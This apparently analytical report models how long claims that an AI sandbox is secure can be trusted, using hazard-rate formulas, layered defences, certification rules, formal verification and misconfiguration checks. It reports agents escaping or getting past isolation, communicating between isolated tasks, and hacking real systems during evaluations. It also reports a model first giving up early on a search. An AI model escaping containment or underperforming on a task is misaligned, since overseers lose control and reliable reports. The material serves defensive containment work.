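At two flaws a month, even the 5% limit is shorter than Canonical's target for workarounds, and no distribution could test a kernel properly in that time. An operator that needs this level of safety from a container on a shared kernel would have to be ready to pause its agents within hours of a disclosure.

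At one flaw a year, the 5% limit allows time for a normal two-week release and a few days of the operator's own tests. A small microVM monitor might have a rate that low, though recent disclosures in two of the three microVM engines show that the rate can rise quickly once people start looking. A sandbox with one relevant flaw a year and a 30-day gap has an 8% chance of having an open flaw at a given moment, compared with 18% for a container with two a month and a three-day gap. For an operator who already patches within a few days, moving the most capable agents to a simpler sandbox may therefore reduce the risk from public flaws more than patching faster would.

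## How long a claim of secure containment can be trusted

Fast patching can't close flaws that nobody has published, so any claim that a sandbox is secure weakens as the agent inside keeps searching for them. The assurance lifespan is how long such a claim holds before the risk exceeds a given limit.

### A formula for the lifespan

Let *h* be the total hazard, which is the sum of the hazard rates of all the hidden flaws that would each be enough for an escape. If *h* is constant, the chance that the agent has found at least one of them after *t* years is 1 − e<sup>−*ht*</sup>. The lifespan ends when this chance reaches the operator's risk limit, *p*. Solving for *t* gives

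*t* = −ln(1 − *p*)/*h*.

For a limit *p* of 5%, −ln(1 − *p*) is 0.0513. Dividing this by 0.145 a year, the human-era hazard for a single flaw, gives 0.354 years, or 129 days.

| Flaws and search | 10% limit | 5% limit | 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flaw, human-era search | 265 days | 129 days | 25 days |
| Ten flaws, human-era search | 27 days | 13 days | 2.5 days |
| Ten flaws, search ten times faster | 2.7 days | 1.3 days | 6 hours |

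These figures illustrate how sensitive the lifespan is to its inputs, but they are not measurements. Nobody knows how many escape flaws a particular sandbox has, and the 0.145 comes from searches by people, not by an agent.

The lifespan is much shorter than the average wait for an escape, about a twentieth as long at a 5% limit. An agent that takes 128 days on average to find a way out, like the one with $1,000 a day in an earlier example, would reach a 5% limit in less than a week.

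Uncertainty about the hazard can greatly shorten the time for which a claim of secure containment can be trusted. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 90% chance that the first row of the table describes a sandbox and a 10% chance that the last row does. The overall chance of an escape reaches 5% after about 15 days, compared with 129 days if the first row is certain to be right.

Renewing the claim reduces the risk only if the operator has found and fixed flaws since the last claim, or otherwise changed the sandbox to lower the hazard. With ten flaws and human-era search, an operator could check every 13 days that the agent is still inside and issue a new claim with the same 5% limit. Each claim would be correct, but if the sandbox stayed the same, the chance of an escape at some point in the year would be 77%.

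### What two years of expert review were worth

People often trust software or a mathematical method because experts have studied it for years without finding a serious weakness. That trust can end quickly, as it did with HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. Its designers meant it to resist attacks by future quantum computers and submitted it to NIST as a candidate standard. According to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026), HAWK reached the third round on 14 May after 18 months of evaluation.

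HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic sent HAWK's designers an attack in June. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. A researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography occasionally guided the model.

The attack reduced the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Versions with larger keys are still impractical to attack, but users would need keys twice as long to get the security they had expected, which removes much of HAWK's appeal. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* records that the designers have withdrawn HAWK.

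The comparison of 60 hours with two years overstates the model's achievement. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said three or four earlier attacks had come very close, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of those attacks, thought only a modest step was missing. A human reached similar results later the same week. Late failures also happened before AI took part in the reviews. SIKE, an earlier candidate in NIST's programme, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

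So the review had been useful, but two years without a successful attack were weaker evidence of security than they seemed. If the hazard is constant at 3/*T* a year, there is a 5% chance of getting through *T* years without a discovery. A clean record of that length therefore rules out only higher hazards, at 95% confidence. At a hazard of 3/*T*, the lifespan formula gives a lifespan of about *T*/58 for a 5% limit on the chance of a discovery.

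By this cautious standard, two clean years support a claim of secure containment for about 12 days, and a 129-day claim requires nearly 21 clean years. Even these figures hold only if future searchers are no better than past ones.

A failed search by an AI model can also mislead because the model may have given up too early. In the same project, Anthropic asked Claude to improve on the best attacks against weakened versions of AES, a widely used cipher. At first Claude concluded that there was nothing easy to find and would not pursue the problem seriously. A researcher sent a few short messages urging it to look for new ideas, and within about a week it had found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. The attack is still impractical and doesn't affect the full cipher.

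### What a claim should name

The risk of escape depends on which agent is searching for flaws, so "this sandbox is secure" is incomplete, just as "this bridge is strong enough" is incomplete without a weight limit. A claim should name the model, its agent software and tools, and the instructions it was given in testing. It should also give the version and configuration of all the software that contains the agent, and an expiry date.

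A claim of secure containment needs a limit on computing spending as well as time, because a larger budget allows more searching in the same number of days. OpenAI's Linux search cost $1,280 per exploitable flaw. At that rate, an agent would reach a 5% chance of finding a way out after spending about $6,600 if 1% of such flaws allowed an escape, or about $66,000 if only 0.1% did. The operator should count spending across all runs and end the claim at the date or the spending limit, whichever comes first. Because it is difficult to separate an agent's searching from its ordinary work, the safe choice is to count everything it spends.

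A complete claim might be that a named model, using at most $5,000 of computing in total, has less than a 5% chance of escaping before 1 March from a containment system that runs listed software versions. A reader can check whether each of those conditions still holds.

Much of this is already routine for certified security products. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) requires the public report on a certified product to list its components with their version numbers, the configuration the evaluators tested, the assumptions about its surroundings, and the period of validity. The closest equivalent to naming the model is a grade for how deeply the evaluators searched for vulnerabilities.

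### What should end a claim early

A stronger model should end the claim immediately, even if nothing else has changed. Suppose a 13-day claim is six days old when the operator brings in a model that searches for flaws 5.7 times as well, the ratio between two OpenAI models on Linux. The remaining seven days shrink to a little over one.

OpenAI faced this situation in August 2026, when it decided that its Astra models might have reached the critical level of cyberattack ability under its framework. It applied its strictest security requirements to all work with those models, and a significant number of training and evaluation jobs stayed paused until engineers could move them into environments that met the requirements. OpenAI no longer considered the old environments adequate for the new models, even though those environments had not become weaker.

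If a newly public flaw could contribute to an escape, the claim of secure containment should be suspended until the fix is installed. Installing the fix creates a new software version, so the old claim shouldn't automatically resume.

Configuration changes are easier to miss because many seem too small to matter. An engineer may open a network connection for one task and forget to close it. Under the European Commission's rules, several minor changes can together amount to a major one. An operator can automate much of the checking for such changes by recording a digital fingerprint of the approved software and settings, comparing it before each task with what is running, and refusing to start the agent if they differ.

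The expiry date is a backstop for changes that nobody notices. It works best if agents stop by default when the claim expires, because busy people can easily put off acting on a warning.

### Certificates that last five years

Security certificates have expiry dates, but these have little to do with how long a product can resist attack. The best-known certificates follow the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security. Until 2019, these certificates could remain valid indefinitely. The participating countries then agreed on a default of five years. CCDB's *Certificate validity* (2021), a procedure under their agreement, describes this default as a balance between the needs of certification bodies and those of business.

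Under the procedure, the five years govern administrative matters, such as how long a product stays on the public list. A certificate is technically valid only at the time of issue, because nobody can predict how attack methods will develop. Users have to decide for themselves whether the product is still suitable.

For an assurance lifespan of five years, with at most a 5% chance of a discovery in that time, the total hazard would have to be about 0.01 a year. The human-era hazard for a single flaw is 0.145 a year, about 14 times as high, and at that rate the chance of a discovery within five years would be 52%.

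PSA Certified, which certifies the security of hardware and software, doesn't put expiry dates on its certificates. Its *Certificate Validity* warns that confidence in a certificate declines over time and recommends that holders consider renewing every year. This avoids implying that a product is safe until a particular date, but readers have to judge how far attack methods have advanced, and most are poorly placed to do so.

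Common Criteria schemes can extend a certificate through re-assessment, in which evaluators test the unchanged product against current attacks. The schemes have different rules for products that fail. In Japan, according to IPA, which publishes the scheme's rules, a failed product can keep its certificate until the original expiry date if the re-assessment report and the lower level of resistance the product reached are published. Otherwise, the certificate is no longer valid. Under the European rules, the certification body withdraws the certificate and may issue a new one with a different scope.

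The Japanese approach has some merit for AI containment. A sandbox that can no longer contain the newest model may still be suitable for a weaker one, and operators could learn from a published result which models it can still contain.

Certification is harder to maintain when software is patched often. The European Commission lists fixing an exploitable flaw as an example of a major change, which requires a new evaluation. An operator may therefore have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a fixed version without a current certificate. The rules reduce this problem by letting evaluators assess a manufacturer's patching procedure in advance. For a sandbox that needs a new kernel every week or two, certifying the process that tests and replaces the software would make more sense than certifying each version.

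### Safety cases and developers' own rules

Safety cases come closer to what containment needs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organized argument, built to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. One for a sandbox would state the main claim and link it to the assumptions and evidence that support it. If a piece of evidence failed, those links would show which parts of the argument depended on it.

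AI developers have started to adopt the idea of safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complications.

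OpenAI's guidelines include a version of early expiry. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, this should trigger a plan to pause all affected training runs. Security teams should attack the sandboxes continuously and fix what they find. A colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the argument, and each of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the run.

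That review would be stronger if the safety case stated a risk limit, a budget and an expiry date, because the dissenting colleague could then challenge the estimate behind each. Without these numbers, two reviewers might both accept that a sandbox is "secure" while disagreeing by a factor of a hundred about how long it would stay secure.

OpenAI has also re-tested its containment by having its strongest models attack it, as described in *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026). The models found ways past some of the boundaries, and OpenAI strengthened its defences as it resumed frontier training. Because the attackers were the kind of agent the containment has to hold, this is better evidence than a certificate based on human attackers, but it is only valid until the next model.

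Anthropic's policy has a similar trigger for its wider analysis of risk. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a summary of the policy, the company must publish a discussion of how the analysis changes if a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in its last Risk Report. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request outside review of these reports. What counts as "significantly" more capable is a matter of judgement. For containment, measuring how much better a model has become at finding software flaws would be a better test than a general impression of its capability, since flaw-finding and general capability can improve by very different amounts.

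### What makes containment last longer

Exposing less code reduces the number of flaws an agent can reach, and halving the total hazard doubles how long the claim can be trusted. The gain is much larger if the remaining code is simple enough that it may have no escape flaw. If there is only a 4% chance that it contains one the agent could find, a 5% limit on the chance of escape holds until the code or the model changes.

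If there is a 10% chance that such a flaw exists, the lifespan for a 5% limit ends when the agent would have had a 50% chance of finding the flaw if it existed. At a hazard of 0.145 a year, that lifespan is 4.8 years, compared with 129 days if the flaw is certain to exist. The operator needs good evidence for the 10% figure, though, and the best available is a thorough search with the agent's own model.

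Independent layers help most when the risk limit is strict. Suppose a sandbox has two layers, each with ten flaws and human-era search, and the agent must find a flaw in both to escape. The chance that it has done so after *t* years is (1 − e<sup>−1.45*t*</sup>)<sup>2</sup>, which reaches 5% after about 64 days. One layer alone reaches 5% after 13 days, so the second makes the sandbox last about five times as long. With a 1% limit, the second layer extends the lifespan from 2.5 days to 27, more than tenfold.

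Any weakness that the layers share limits how long containment can be trusted. If a single flaw with a hazard of 0.145 a year would defeat every layer at once, the chance of a breach reaches 5% within 129 days, however many layers there are. Two layers are less independent than they look if they run the same kernel or if one administrator's password can switch off both. OpenAI designed its newer network controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks.

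Short runs from a clean state reduce the risk of escape much more when a sandbox has several layers than when it has one. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of breaking a given layer in 30 days of work. With one layer, 30 one-day runs carry the same 10% risk as one continuous run, because the agent spends the same total time searching. With two such layers, a continuous run has a 1% chance of breaking both. If the operator restores the sandbox every day, the agent has to break both on the same day, and the chance over the 30 days falls to about 0.04%.

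Restoring the machine helps only if the agent can't carry its discoveries from one run to the next. It can do so if it keeps notes in shared storage, or if the developer trains the model on its earlier attempts. In OpenAI's tests, agents also found ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. A clean state therefore has to cover everything a later run could read, including services shared by many sandboxes.

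### What a mathematical proof can guarantee

Formal verification can remove certain flaws regardless of which model is searching for them. Engineers write a precise specification of what a program should do, then construct a computer-checked proof that the code meets it. The best-known example for containment is seL4, a very small kernel. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what their specification requires. Later proofs showed that the kernel can keep programs from reading or changing one another's data without permission. For some processors, they also extended the guarantee to the machine code that runs.

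If the assumptions hold, the verified code has no memory errors or other departures from its specification. This protection doesn't weaken as AI models improve, because there are no such flaws for them to find. A clean record or a failed search for flaws doesn't give a comparable guarantee.

The remaining risk lies in the proofs' assumptions. The proofs assume that the processor works as described and that certain parts of the kernel, including its startup code, are correct. Devices that can write directly to memory need separate controls. The main proofs don't rule out timing leaks, in which one program learns something about another from how long operations take. They apply only to particular processors and build settings, and the specification has to describe what the operator needs.

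An agent sandbox also needs much more than a kernel. Most agents depend on ordinary Linux tools, so an operator would probably run Linux as a guest on top of seL4, with a monitor to imitate its devices. The kernel's proof doesn't cover the monitor. The kernel does limit the damage, because an agent that takes over the monitor gets only the access the operator gave the monitor. If that includes an open network connection, the agent may not need to attack the kernel.

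How much verification helps depends on how much of the total hazard came from the verified part. Suppose eight of a sandbox's ten escape flaws were in the kernel, and a verified kernel removes all eight. The other two are as easy to find as before, but the lifespan for a 5% limit rises from 13 days to 65.

Verification has also taken a lot of work. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for a kernel several thousand times smaller than Linux, and developers have to update the proof when they change the code. Verification suits small components that rarely change and that everything else depends on.

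### Mistakes that flaw statistics miss

All of these calculations assume that the sandbox is closed when the agent starts. Several incidents in 2026, including the four in which Claude models gained access to real organizations' systems, began with an open network.

It is hard to estimate a failure rate from such incidents. Kovacs reports that models from both Anthropic and Meta hacked real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and that all of these cases involved tests by the same outside firm, Irregular. The incidents may therefore reflect a few mistakes in that firm's procedures. An operator with a different set-up could face a much lower or much higher risk.

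A developer's claim that its own sandbox is secure doesn't cover a copy of its model that someone else is testing on another network. After incidents in outside tests of its models, OpenAI said it would review its approach to third-party testing, including how it assesses requests for internet access and what isolation it expects.

Even a small chance of such a mistake can use up most of the risk limit before the agent begins. If there is a chance *c* that the sandbox is already open, and an agent would get out immediately if it was, the lifespan becomes

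*t* = ln((1 − *c*)/(1 − *p*))/*h*.

If the software has one flaw, the search for flaws runs at its human-era rate, and the risk that containment is insecure must stay below 5%, a claim of secure containment holds for 129 days. A 3% chance that the sandbox is already open at the start shortens this to 52 days. If that chance is 5% or more, the claim is false from the start, however few flaws the software has.

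Many of these mistakes, unlike latent flaws, are easy to look for. Before each run, an automated check inside the sandbox can try to reach addresses and services that should be blocked. If it caught 90% of the mistakes, the 3% chance would fall to 0.3%, and the lifespan would recover to about 122 days. People who did not configure the network should write the check, because those who did might repeat the same misunderstanding in it.

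Misconfiguration doesn't explain every serious case. In the July incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI's models got past controls intended to isolate them, according to the company's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Checking the configuration would not remove the need for stronger sandboxes in a case like that.

Operators can also prepare for containment to fail. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes sandboxes as one layer of protection alongside alignment, monitoring and other safeguards. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training takes place offline and stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. These measures can reduce the harm from a break, but they don't lengthen the assurance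 lifespan, which ends at the first break. An operator with reliable monitoring and a fast shutdown could therefore reasonably accept a higher risk limit than one without them.
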